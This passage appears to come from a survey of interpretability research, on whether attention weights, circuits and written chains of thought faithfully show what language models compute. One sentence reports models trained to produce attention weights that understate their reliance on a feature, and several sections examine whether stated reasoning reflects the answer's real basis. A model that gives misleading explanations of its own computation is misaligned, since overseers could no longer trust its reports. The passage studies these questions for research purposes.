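| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| BiLSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the original BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original weights are not arbitrary. They tend to fall on words informative about the answer. The network did much worse with the alternative weights, except on the anaemia records.

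But the guided network is a different model, so its success shows that the highlighted words are useful for the task, not that the BiLSTM used them. The models trained to attend differently closely matched the originals' predictions even though their weights were mostly poor guides, so a BiLSTM can classify well without informative weights. A heat map could therefore highlight sensible words that help other models or human readers, without showing which words led to its own model's answer. The guide test is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

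Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted much of this. They wrote that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible account or a faithful one. They added that their alternative models should make anyone looking for a single faithful interpretation cautious. Researchers have also trained models to produce attention weights that understate the models' reliance on a feature.

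The attention weights in these classifiers revealed almost nothing about which words the classifiers had access to. A BiLSTM can carry information from "waste" to every other hidden state, so even a weight of zero on that word would not show that the classifier lacked that information. Neither side tested a claim about what procedure the model followed. If removing "waste" changes the prediction, the model might be responding to that word alone, to the phrase "waste of time", or to the whole sentence in a way that would correctly handle "not a waste of time". Telling these apart would require new sentences on which the three procedures give different answers, because rearranging the weights on the old sentences cannot distinguish them.

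### Designs that tie weights to content

Other researchers accepted that ordinary attention is unreliable and tried to build models in which it would be faithful. Tutek and Šnajder wanted each hidden state to stay close to the word it stands for. One of their methods adds a training penalty that grows with the distance between a word's hidden state and its embedding. Another also trains the model to fill in masked words, to help it retain information about each word.

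The penalty made predictions depend far more on the attention weights. On film reviews, an ordinary model had an F1 score of 88.3 out of 100, and a model trained with the penalty scored slightly lower, at 87.1. Replacing the learned weights with uniform ones lowered the ordinary model's score by 10.0 points and the other model's by 56.2.

Greater dependence on the weights as a whole does not show that each highly weighted word mattered, and Tutek and Šnajder say that their change is "by no means" sufficient. It also seems to work less well in deeper models. In a preliminary test with three recurrent layers instead of one, switching to uniform weights lowered the penalised model's score by only 7.6 points. The extra layers gave information new ways to spread before it reached the attention layer.

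Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, added a score for each word in the vocabulary, which the model learns for the task and which does not depend on context. The attention layer then computes:

output = Σ_i weight_i × word score_i × hidden state_i

They tested several versions of the word scores on five datasets and five kinds of network, including BERT. The clearest gains came when they ranked words by gradient, either alone or multiplied by the attention weight. With one common type of attention, removing the top word by gradient alone changed 6.9% of classifications in ordinary models and 10.9% in models with the simplest version of the word scores. For weight multiplied by gradient, the figure rose from 8.2% to 11.8%. When they ranked words by the raw weight alone, it fell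 from 5.4% to 4.3%. One likely reason is that the word score in the formula now determines part of each word's contribution, and the attention weight doesn't include that score, just as it doesn't include the gates in some newer transformers.

A more recent proposal applies this approach to a language model. *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (Diederich, 2025) divides a text into blocks of neighbouring tokens with similar embeddings, which ideally correspond to phrases, and penalises attention between blocks during training. The penalty is weak in early layers and strong in late ones. In the version that Diederich recommends for GPT-2 small, whose 12 layers he numbers from 0 to 11, its strength is:

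strength = (layer / 11)^5

This schedule sets the penalty strength to about 0.02 at layer 5, 0.62 at layer 10 and 1 at the last layer. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose 4%, from 7.57 without any penalty to 7.87 with this schedule. A full penalty in every layer raised it by 22%.

Diederich claims that when such a model attends to a block, the attention contributes directly to the computation, so "there is no gap between explanation and mechanism". This is true in one sense, but only because attention weights are part of the mechanism in any transformer. The gap arises when someone infers from a weight which information affected the answer. The penalty does little to close this gap because early layers remain almost free to mix information across the whole text, so by the last layer a block's vectors may contain information from every earlier block.

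The constraint is also loose. Diederich scores how closely attention follows the blocks, with higher scores meaning closer. His recommended model scored 0.194, compared with 0.119 for ordinary GPT-2 and 0.509 for the model with a full penalty in every layer. He presents this looseness as useful flexibility, and it probably explains why the constraint reduces performance only slightly. But the looseness is hard to reconcile with his statement that the design guarantees block-structured attention.

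Diederich's example sentence begins "The neural network detected suspicious activity" and ends with "safety alert." In the last layer, 58.4% of the final full stop's attention went to the block "The neural network" and 5.1% to "detected suspicious activity". Diederich infers that the model based its "safety decision" mainly on the subject of the sentence. But the model was predicting the token after the full stop, not deciding whether to raise an alert. The favoured block also contains the first token of the text, which is often an attention sink. Diederich did not test whether changing the block changed the prediction. He acknowledges that the design's value for interpretation still needs validation and suggests asking experts whether the patterns reveal meaningful reasoning, which would measure plausibility.

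*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard. An explanation's scores must predict the effects of interventions within a stated tolerance, and the interventions must be of a kind the model was trained on, such as replacing a token with a mask in a model that learned from masked text. The second condition makes Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to hand-inserted weights more precise, since a model's response to a state that did not occur in training may reveal little about how it normally works. Diederich's measurements test neither condition.

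### Raising attention in language models

The 2019 experiments tested whether predictions survive a change in attention. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) asked whether directing more attention to apparently important tokens makes language models better at using earlier text. They studied function words, among which they count articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. They hypothesized that these frequent tokens might relay information along a sentence, in which case giving them more attention should help.

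Dangal and Shakya added a constant of up to 2 to the attention score of every function word, in every head and layer, before softmax. At the highest setting, average attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24%. They then measured the effect at various distances between tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Random seeds | Effect of raising attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 10 | No significant improvement |
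| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.24 billion | 2 | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.32 billion | 5 | Better at short distances, worse at long ones, about zero overall |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.21 billion | 2 | Worse |

In OPT-1.3B, the average gain was 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens, and the average loss was 0.3 points at 40 to 90 tokens. The larger Llama model's worst result was a 5-point loss, but Dangal and Shakya call this preliminary because it comes from only two seeds.

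The experiment improves on correlations because Dangal and Shakya checked that attention had moved before testing whether anything else changed. However, they checked this only for tokens five positions apart. At the longer distances where they found little or no benefit, the intervention may not have shifted attention much. They also report the effects as changes in "degradation", a word they use both for attention weakening with distance and for predictions getting worse, so it is unclear how directly the figures measure retrieval.

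A separate experiment measured retrieval more directly. Dangal and Shakya gave the models four similar facts about people with invented names, followed by a cue for one of them, and checked whether the correct name ranked above the other three. When the fact was 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded 84% of the time and the smaller Llama model 58.5%, compared with about 25% for guessing. Average attention falls off faster with distance in the Llama model than in OPT, so one would expect the Llama model to do worse, as it did. Dangal and Shakya, however, describe the result as the opposite of what attention patterns suggest.

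Other figures from the same experiment support their conclusion better. Both models retrieved the fact only about 36% of the time when it was 10 tokens back, where average attention is several times higher than at 80 tokens back, so retrieval improved as attention fell. But moving the target also changed the spacing between the facts, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words help through the information in their vectors, not through the amount of attention they receive. Their evidence is that inserting commas near clause boundaries harmed GPT-2's predictions less than inserting random words did, and improved the rank of the correct word in the larger Llama model. A new comma gives the model another position at which to compute, whereas extra attention only increases the use of existing positions. However, the random words were inserted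 at random places, so the commas' advantage may come partly from their placement.

These results count against using average attention as a measure of importance, at least in models of this size. They are weaker evidence about individual heads, because adding the same constant everywhere could strengthen a helpful connection in one head and disrupt another elsewhere, leaving no overall benefit. When Kamath and colleagues altered the features that direct particular heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model's answers changed.

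## Can different computations leave the same trace?

An attention trace can support a claim about a model's procedure only if different procedures leave different traces. But models that solve the same problem may attend in very different ways, and models with the same attention pattern may follow different procedures. An auditor may therefore learn little from whether an expected pattern is present. Brunner and colleagues proved a version of the first possibility for a single head, which can produce the same output from different attention weights. Researchers have studied both possibilities in whole models, often using strings of brackets, because they know the right answer for these tasks and several ways to reach it.

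### The bracket task

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to continue bracket strings such as "[(()". In a valid string, brackets close in the right order and with the right type, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. After "[(()", the next bracket must either open a new pair or be ")", because the most recent unclosed bracket is the first "(".

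The textbook procedure for matching brackets uses a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end. It adds each opening bracket to the end of the list and removes it when its closing bracket arrives, so the last item is always the next bracket to close. A transformer might do the same job with a head that puts nearly all its attention weight on the last unmatched opening bracket. Ebrahimi and colleagues reported such stack-like patterns in 2020, and a reader of attention heat maps would hope to find them.

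### Why a matched pair must cancel out

Wen and colleagues worked out what a two-layer transformer needs in order to predict perfectly on strings of any length. They assumed that its first layer passes on only the type of each bracket and how deeply it is nested. The second layer's attention scores then have to satisfy a balance condition for every opening bracket and its partner:

score(i, opening) − score(i, closing) = the same number at every closing bracket i

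Softmax takes exponentials of the scores, so a fixed difference between two scores gives a fixed ratio between their weights. Suppose an opening bracket always gets three times the weight of the matching closing bracket. If the closing bracket's value vector points in the opposite direction and is three times as long, their contributions always cancel. The task requires this because a completed pair doesn't affect which bracket must close next.

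The condition barely constrains the attention weights. The ratio could be 3, 1 or 0.1, and it could vary with the type and depth of the pair. If it is always 1, the head can attend equally to every token. The table compares idealised stack-like attention with uniform attention after "[(()". The letters stand for value vectors, which differ between the two opening round brackets because those brackets are at different depths.

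| | Start marker | [ | ( | ( | ) | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value vector | 0 | a | b | c | −c | |
| Stack-like weights | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | b |
| Uniform weights | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2a + 0.2b |

The stack-like head outputs b, which identifies the bracket to close. The uniform head outputs a mixture of both unmatched brackets, and the feed-forward block has to pick out the deeper one. The attention trace leaves out that block, so it doesn't show the crucial step of finding the last unmatched bracket. When Wen and colleagues fixed the attention to be uniform and trained everything else, the models reached over 99% accuracy.

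They also proved that a perfect model must satisfy the balance condition. If a matched pair left a small residue instead of cancelling, inserting a thousand copies of the pair would make the residue a thousand times larger, while the contribution of the unmatched brackets stayed the same. The model rescales the total before using it, so with enough copies that contribution would become too small to determine which bracket to close.

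The proof that balance is enough relies on a six-layer feed-forward block and a limit on how deeply brackets can nest. The proof that balance is necessary assumes perfect predictions at every length, but Wen and colleagues also proved an approximate version for models that are nearly perfect on strings of limited length. Restricting the first layer strengthens their case, because if even this narrow class of models allows many attention patterns, a broader class allows at least as many.

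### What the trained models learned

A theorem about possible solutions does not show which ones training finds, so Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings of brackets. The strings had fewer than 28 brackets, of two types, nested up to four deep. All the models chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time. Most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack, and the patterns changed with the random starting point.

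To measure this variation, Wen and colleagues trained models from 40 starting points and added up the squared differences between their attention tables for a string of 16 brackets. The average difference between two models was 2.20 when the models received information about position and 2.27 when they did not. Pairs of random tables differed by 2.85. But in a design whose first layer passed on only bracket type and depth, the average was 0.24. Many patterns are theoretically possible in that design too, so the number of possible solutions is a poor guide to how many training will produce.

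Models with different heat maps may still follow the same procedure. Two models could cancel matched pairs at different ratios but otherwise work the same way. An auditor who compared their attention would then overestimate the difference between them.

Despite their high accuracy, the models did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, especially when matched pairs cancelled poorly. Wen and colleagues improved performance on long strings by penalizing the models during training whenever a completed group of brackets at the start changed later predictions. An auditor with only the trace could not have used poor cancellation as a warning sign, because measuring it requires the value vectors as well as the attention weights.

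Wen and colleagues also found readable patterns that had nothing to do with the task. They trained a four-layer model to copy strings of brackets with over 96% accuracy. One layer attended to closing brackets, as if these had a special role, but copying a token requires no information from other positions because the running vector already carries the token forward. In another copying model, some heads attended to the current position, which suits the task, while others attended to closing brackets. A clear pattern may therefore reflect the model's procedure or be irrelevant to it, and the heat map does not show which.

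### Inspecting one component at a time

Wen and colleagues proved that a single weight matrix can be as uninformative to an auditor as an attention trace. Weight matrices are the tables of learned numbers that produce queries, keys, values and other vectors. The proof starts with a large transformer whose parameters are random, and prunes it by setting some of them to zero. If the network is large enough, it can almost certainly be pruned to behave like any given smaller transformer. The pruned network needs only some of its layers to do this. The others, which can be at any depth, just pass their input along.

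Whichever matrix an auditor picks in the random network, somebody could therefore prune the network into two models that perform different tasks but have identical versions of that matrix, so inspecting it would not distinguish them. The proof uses a network with four times as many layers as the small one and a modified normalisation step. It shows that such pairs exist but does not show that ordinary training produces them, and it covers only one matrix at a time.

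Wen and colleagues criticize "myopic" methods, which interpret a component without considering the rest of the network. They do not conclude that transformers are impossible to understand. They accept that readable attention patterns can emerge, and that researchers can work out the circuit (the set of components that carries out a task) in a particular model.

### How many explanations fit a tiny network?

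Studying the whole network and intervening on it provides much more evidence, but several explanations may still fit. A mechanism is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the available data. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether common standards for explaining neural networks identify a single mechanism. The networks it tested had no attention and were small enough to search exhaustively.

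One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. One way checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1, checks whether only the second is 1, and outputs 1 if either check passes.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits in the network that could compute XOR on their own, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then labelled each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, in every way that fitted the neurons' activity. This produced 45,543 explanations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

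Next, they worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. Neurons counted as a match only if changing them affected the network's output in the same way as changing the corresponding step would affect the algorithm's output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. A researcher who had thought of only one algorithm could have found a perfect match for it and never looked for the other.

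When the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, probably because the network had fewer spare neurons for each task. Keeping only the simplest circuits still left more than one.

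Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons, so some of the 45,543 explanations may describe redundant parts of the network rather than different ways of computing XOR. The networks were also tiny, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so there was little behaviour to test explanations against. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may differ, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale has to show why.

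### Many circuits, one mechanism

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in five models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence. If the text contains "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C", the right continuation is "D". The researchers kept the task the same but varied how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixture of them.

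An automated method found each circuit by removing connections between components when doing so barely changed the output. Running it three times for each model and set of words produced 75 circuits. In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency bands shared on average only 37% of all the connections that appeared in either. Two circuits from the same band shared only 38%, so most of the variation had little to do with whether the words were rare or common.

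Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered by taking the connections found for all five sets of words and adding those found for only one. The additions improved accuracy on the other sets by 81 to 97% as much as on the set they came from. In every model except the smallest, the connections found for at least three sets recovered at least 99% of the accuracy missing when only the connections common to all five were used. The connections that seemed to specialise in rare words were mostly interchangeable parts of a mechanism that also handled common words.

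They also swapped internal vectors between prompts. The model gave the other prompt's answer almost exactly as often when the two prompts came from different bands as when they came from the same band. This is weaker evidence of a shared procedure, because the swaps they report were in late layers, where the model may already have found the answer. The result may show only that the model stores answers to both kinds of prompt in the same form.

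The tests could detect real differences in at least one setting. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. They selected six models in which the two tasks used separate routes, as shown by disabling the attention or feed-forward blocks. In these models, connections specific to one task did not help with the other.

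This makes the huge numbers from the XOR network less alarming, because many circuits can be alternative descriptions of one mechanism. But Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits for only one simple task, with a smaller repeat on subject–verb agreement, and did not search for rival algorithms that fit the same circuit. Their method also assigns each connection a single result for all positions in the text, which could hide some differences. They note that the opposite mistake is also possible, since other researchers have found the same component carrying different information on different prompts.

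### When the difference matters

Having several explanations is harmless when they all support the claim in question. If two circuits in the potassium case both carry information from the laboratory result, and changing that result changes the answer, the use claim holds whichever circuit an auditor prefers. Similarly, either algorithm is enough to predict the XOR network's output, because the two agree on all four inputs. But the claim that the network first checks whether both inputs are 1 is a procedure claim, which requires evidence against the other algorithm.

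Telling two procedures apart matters more when they agree on every test but disagree on other inputs. Given only round brackets, a nesting rule accepts a string if its brackets pair up in the right order, while a counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Both accept "(())" and reject "(((", but only the counting rule accepts "())(".

A model that only counts brackets and one that also checks their nesting can have exactly the same attention trace. Suppose both have two layers of uniform attention and represent an opening bracket as 1 and a closing bracket as −1. At each position, the first layer computes the average so far, which for "())(" is 1, 0, −1/3 and 0. The counting model accepts the string because the last average is 0. In the nesting model, a feed-forward block also marks any position with a negative average, which means that closing brackets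 outnumber opening ones up to that point. The second layer passes the mark at the third position to the end, and the model rejects the string.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The models could learn to check either for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or for correct nesting, because every training string satisfied both rules or neither. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of this kind. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings that had equal numbers of each bracket in an invalid order. Some models followed the counting rule, others mostly followed the nesting rule, and a few single-layer models judged these strings by their first bracket alone.

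Small changes to the training data can decide which rule a model learns. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained 100 models on the original data for this task, and the models rejected an average of 31% of the strings that only the counting rule accepts. The researchers then added strings made invalid only by two extra closing brackets at the end. All 100 models trained on this data learned to count, and the average fell to 0.4%. Adding a different kind of invalid string raised the average to 50%. Both rules reject all the added strings, so an auditor could not have told from the labels alone which rule the data favoured.

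Attention did provide some evidence about which rule Li and colleagues' models followed. In some heads, the attention weights from the end of the string distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Models with a head that showed this pattern on ordinary strings were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the ambiguous ones. Inferring the rule from the pattern is a reverse inference, but Li and colleagues could check it because they had hundreds of models and knew which rule each followed. Someone auditing a single large model usually has no such set of models to compare it with.

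An attention pattern that predicts the rule may not help the model carry it out. Li and colleagues retested the models after making every head attend uniformly. Models with heads that had consistently favoured the positions with too many closing brackets became worse at rejecting invalid strings, as one would expect if this attention helped. But models with heads whose preference had depended on the end of the string became better at rejecting them, so their attention had interfered with the nesting rule it indicated.

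On ordinary strings, the same intervention reduced accuracy by 0.6% on average. An auditor who intervened only on those strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered, although they had substantial effects on the strings where the rules disagree.

In the potassium case, the careful procedure and the shortcut of refusing the drug at any abnormal number give different answers only for patients with low potassium. If the test set includes no such patients, a perfect score cannot show which procedure the model follows. A sensible heat map cannot show this either, because the model may attend to the result in the same way under both procedures.

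## Does attention to written reasoning show that the answer used it?

Suppose a model writes a chain of thought before advising against spironolactone. As it generates the answer, it can attend both to the laboratory result and to sentences it has just written, such as "The drug would push the level higher". An auditor who finds a large attention weight on that sentence may conclude that the answer depended on it.

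Claims about written reasoning are easier to test than most claims about attention. Researchers can delete a sentence, replace it, or have the model write a different one and continue from there. They can then compare the effect on the answer with the attention the sentence received.

### Attention between sentences

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 chains of thought from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. They picked ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and used one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

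To measure a sentence's effect on the answer, they had the model write the rest of the solution 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. From the first batch, they kept only the continuations whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original. If the final answers in these continuations differed from those in the second batch, the sentence had affected the answer.

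In one problem, a model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted four binary digits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. A few sentences later, the model proposed converting the number to decimal instead, and the share of continuations that reached 19 rose sharply. Earlier studies had forced models to answer immediately after each sentence, a method that misses the importance of this proposal because the model has not yet done the conversion.

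Across the 20 solutions, sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt affected the answer more than sentences that did a calculation. A calculation often follows from a plan, so the model would probably have done it anyway.

Bogdan and colleagues then looked for attention heads that concentrate on a few sentences. For each head, they averaged the attention weights for each pair of sentences and calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. They scored the heads by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest, and called the highest-scoring ones receiver heads. Heads that scored highly on half of the problems tended to do so on the other half (a correlation of 0.67). The top 16 heads also tended to concentrate on the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, although the correlation for randomly chosen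 heads was also fairly high, at 0.45.

Switching off 512 receiver heads, out of 1,920 heads in the model, cut its accuracy on 32 problems from 64% to 28%. Switching off 512 other heads from the same layers cut it to 37%. With 256 heads, the difference was only four points, well within the margin of error. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than others, but this doesn't show that the sentences they favour are important.

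A more direct comparison relates the attention a sentence received from receiver heads to how much that sentence changed the likelihood of later sentences. The rank correlation averaged 0.22 and was positive in 18 of the 20 solutions. This comparison covers a sentence's effect on the rest of the reasoning, not on the answer.

A correlation of 0.22 is too weak for attention to reliably predict a single sentence's effect. If the two measures jointly follow a normal distribution, and we pick two sentences from the same solution, the one with more attention will have the larger effect about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the sentences in the top tenth for attention, about 18% would also be in the top tenth for effect, compared with 10% by chance. The true correlation may be stronger, because the measured effects are noisy estimates from a limited number of continuations. Attention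 could still help researchers choose which sentences to test first, since measuring it takes far less computation than generating hundreds of new solutions.

Some kinds of sentence would mislead anyone who used attention to judge which sentences affected the answer. Sentences that check earlier work received some of the most attention from receiver heads, but had relatively little effect on the final answer. A sentence's position can also affect how much attention it receives. Attention weights sum to 1, so a late sentence shares attention with more earlier sentences, but it is also closer to the sentences that might attend to it. Bogdan and colleagues found no evidence that position explained their results, but they corrected for it only by leaving out nearby sentences.

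They also blocked all attention to one sentence, in every head and layer, and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. Over all pairs of sentences, these changes had a rank correlation of 0.20 with the effects they had found by rewriting the solution. For sentences fewer than five places apart, the correlation was 0.34, which under the same assumption means that the two methods would put two effects in the same order about 62% of the time.

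Overall, the two interventions therefore agreed with each other no better than attention agreed with either of them. One reason is that they measure different things. A sentence that proposes a new plan can redirect the whole solution, so replacing it can have a large effect. Once the model has written out the plan's first steps, it may no longer need the original sentence, so blocking attention to that sentence may have little effect. Blocking also puts the model in a state it never encountered in training. So a low correlation between attention and one of these measures doesn't prove that attention is uninformative, but neither measure gives an auditor grounds to assume that a sentence with a large attention weight had a large effect.

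### Counting letters

*Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) used a task where it is clear how each piece of information should be used. In a long mathematical solution, by contrast, nobody knows in advance how much each sentence should matter. A model saw a sequence of letters, one per turn, and had to say which of two target letters had appeared more often. The standard version had 40 letters, 22 of one target and 18 of the other. After the last letter, the model answered twice, once directly and once after writing out its reasoning.

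The researchers used a regression to estimate how much the letter at each position counted towards the answer:

preference = b + w_1 × x_1 + w_2 × x_2 + … + w_T × x_T

Here the preference is the model's final score for one target letter minus its score for the other. Each x is 1 if the letter at that position is the first target, −1 if it is the second target and 0 if it is neither. The regression fits the constant b and the weights w to the model's answers on many sequences, 200 for most models. A model that counts correctly should have the same weight at every position.

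Suppose the sequence is A, A, A, A, B, B. With a weight of 0.5 at every position and b at zero, the preference for A is 2 − 1 = 1, so the model correctly picks A. With weights of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, the preference is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, and the model wrongly picks B because it relies too much on the latest letters. Xue and colleagues put the letters in random order, so these weights are good evidence of how each position affected the answer, and they support claims about what the answer used in a way that attention weights cannot.

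Without written reasoning, the seven models relied mostly on the last few letters and did about as well as guessing. With it, they did better, and the regression weights were nearly equal across the sequence.

Xue and colleagues recorded attention in four of the models, in five layers each, and analysed only the heads that attended most to the letters. At the last step before the answer, these heads attended mainly to the first and last letters, whether or not the model had written out its reasoning. The first letter may have drawn attention partly because early tokens tend to become attention sinks.

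For direct answers, an attention heat map of the last step would have been roughly accurate, since the models relied heavily on the end of the sequence. When models played ten games in a row without reasoning, their reliance on the last letter and their attention to it both grew. After written reasoning, the letters in the middle of the sequence counted almost as much as the others, but the heat map would have made it look as if the model had neglected them.

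Attention over the whole run explains the difference. In the examples that Xue and colleagues examined closely, attention moved through the letters in order as the model wrote out its count, and in one case again as it checked the count. The last step then attended partly to the written counts. A letter in the middle could therefore affect the answer through a count, even if the last step barely attended to the letter itself. The counts relay information, as the full stop did in the potassium case, but in a form people can read.

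The number of reasoning tokens also fits this account. It grew markedly with the number of letters in every model. It fell only slightly when one target was clearly more common, and changed little when a fifth of the letters were distractors. We would expect this pattern from a model that goes through the letters one at a time.

Xue and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the answer used the written counts. They chose the detailed examples as illustrations, although most others they inspected looked similar, and they did not change the written counts to see whether the answer changed with them. They also did not rule out that the models had already formed a count while reading the letters, and that writing only helped them use it. The largest model used at most 12 billion parameters per token, so bigger models may behave differently.

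The equal regression weights do not show which procedure the model used either. A model that kept a running total would produce them, but so would one that crossed off each A against a B and looked at what was left.

### Shuffling and removing steps

A model might attend to its chain of thought while answering because of its content, or just because it is a large block of recent text. Basu and Chakraborty tried to separate these possibilities by measuring attention from the final answer to the reasoning, first with the sentences in their original order and then with them shuffled. They argued that the two measurements should differ if the model responds to the content of the reasoning, and should be similar if it responds only to the text's position.

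The experiment tested three small models on 50 examples of each of five tasks. The table shows the difference in percentage points between the original and shuffled text.

| Task | DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 19 | 11 | 3 |
| Science questions | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Common-sense questions | 8 | 15 | 3 |
| School mathematics | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Medical questions | 3 | 5 | 2 |

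Basu and Chakraborty count a difference of at least 7 points as a sign that the model processes the meaning of its reasoning. They say they chose this cut-off at a natural break in the results, but the values around it are 5, 6, 7, 7 and 8. With a cut-off of 8, neither of the larger models would count as processing the meaning of its mathematical reasoning. The figures, which compare a "drop" in attention under each condition, are also hard to interpret because Basu and Chakraborty do not explain what the drop is measured from.

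Even a large difference would show only that attention depends on the order of the sentences. Shuffling moves the final sentence, which often states the answer, away from the end. A model that attended to that sentence alone could produce a large difference without using the rest of the reasoning.

Basu and Chakraborty also tested more directly whether answers used the reasoning, by removing sentences as in their comparison of prompts. The results sometimes disagreed with those of the attention test. For Qwen3-0.6B, shuffling mathematical reasoning made no difference to attention, but they report that 55% of removals changed the model's answers. Their main results give the same figure as the average for models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, so it may not be this model's own. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, the attention difference was larger for film reviews than for mathematics, but removing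 a sentence changed 36 to 40% of answers about reviews and more than 91% of answers to mathematics problems. But these removal results come from versions with 32 and 70 billion parameters, so the disagreement might be due to model size.

The removal test can miss steps that the model used, so it isn't automatically right when the two tests disagree. Suppose a chain of thought reads, "Four boxes of six eggs make 24 eggs. Three break, which leaves 21." If a researcher deletes the first sentence, the second still contains the answer, so the first looks unnecessary even though the model needed the 24 to work out the 21. Bogdan and colleagues' method avoids this problem by having the model rewrite everything after the first sentence.

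This probably explains much of the result for Kimi-K2.5, which could solve hardly any school mathematics problems without written reasoning, yet changed only 1.4% of its answers when a single sentence was removed. Basu and Chakraborty call this pattern "scaffolding" and describe the individual steps as interchangeable. The removal test does not establish that the steps are interchangeable, since the egg example would give the same result.

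They argue that redundancy cannot explain the lowest scores, such as the 0.1% they found for GPT-5.4 on film reviews. They reason that if a model has k separate routes to its answer, removing one step disrupts at most one of them, so at most 1/k of removals should change the answer. They conclude that GPT-5.4 would need at least 1,000 routes to explain its score. But their inequality makes 1,000 the maximum, not the minimum. Two complete routes are enough to bring the score to zero, because the model can still reach its answer by one route when the other is disrupted.

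High scores also need checking, because they can come from errors in how answers are recorded. Removing a sentence from its reasoning changed 88% of the answers that OpenAI's o4-mini gave about film reviews, which Basu and Chakraborty take as evidence of genuine reasoning. But when they gave the model the review and only one sentence of its reasoning, it repeated its original answer just 1.6% of the time, while guessing between "positive" and "negative" would match about half the time. Empty or unreadable replies could produce such a low figure, and might also have counted as changed answers in the removal test. In another task, correcting an error in how a program extracted the answers reduced Claude Opus's score from 73% to 3.5%.

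### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Some models do part of their reasoning without writing it down. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* examined models that do this when answering questions about images. Before answering, these models produce a short series of internal vectors, called latents, and feed them back in as input. Developers train the latents to resemble an encoding of a helpful picture, usually a part of the original image.

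The latents received some attention, so someone reading a heat map could conclude that they contributed to the answer. The researchers replaced the latents with zero vectors and measured attention again. The table shows the average share of attention that went to the latent positions.

| Model | From the text just after, own latents | From the text just after, zeros | From the answer, own latents | From the answer, zeros |
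|---|---|---|---|---|
| LanteRn | 0.46% | 2.23% | 0.24% | 1.43% |
| LVR | 4.02% | 5.20% | 1.84% | 2.84% |
| Monet | 1.92% | 7.08% | 1.14% | 1.58% |

In all three models, the answer attended more on average to positions containing only zeros than to the model's own latents, except in Monet's middle layers. The zero positions may act partly as attention sinks, although the study did not test this. The amount of attention a position received did not indicate how much information it contained.

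To test whether the latents affected the answers, the researchers replaced them with zeros, random noise, or latents from an unrelated image, or removed them. They tried all four changes on six versions of four models, with three sets of questions. In each of the 18 combinations, at least one change did not significantly lower the model's performance. Two of the sets had fewer than 300 questions and could have missed modest effects, but the third had 3,000.

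One version of Monet shows why the choice of replacement matters. On a further set of questions about images, it was right 70.2% of the time with its own latents, 69.8% with latents from an unrelated image, and only 33.8% with zeros. The model needed something that looked like a normal latent, but it hardly mattered which image the latent described. An experimenter who tried only zeros would have concluded that the model relied on what the latents contained.

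The researchers also confirmed that their method could detect when a model did use its latents. They retrained LanteRn on puzzles about rotating shapes, with latents that encoded a picture of the rotated shape. The model solved 86% of the puzzles when given the correct latents, compared with 25 to 30% when given the replacement latents and 25% for guessing. It solved only 33% with latents it generated itself, so it had not learned to produce good ones.

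### Scoring steps by attention

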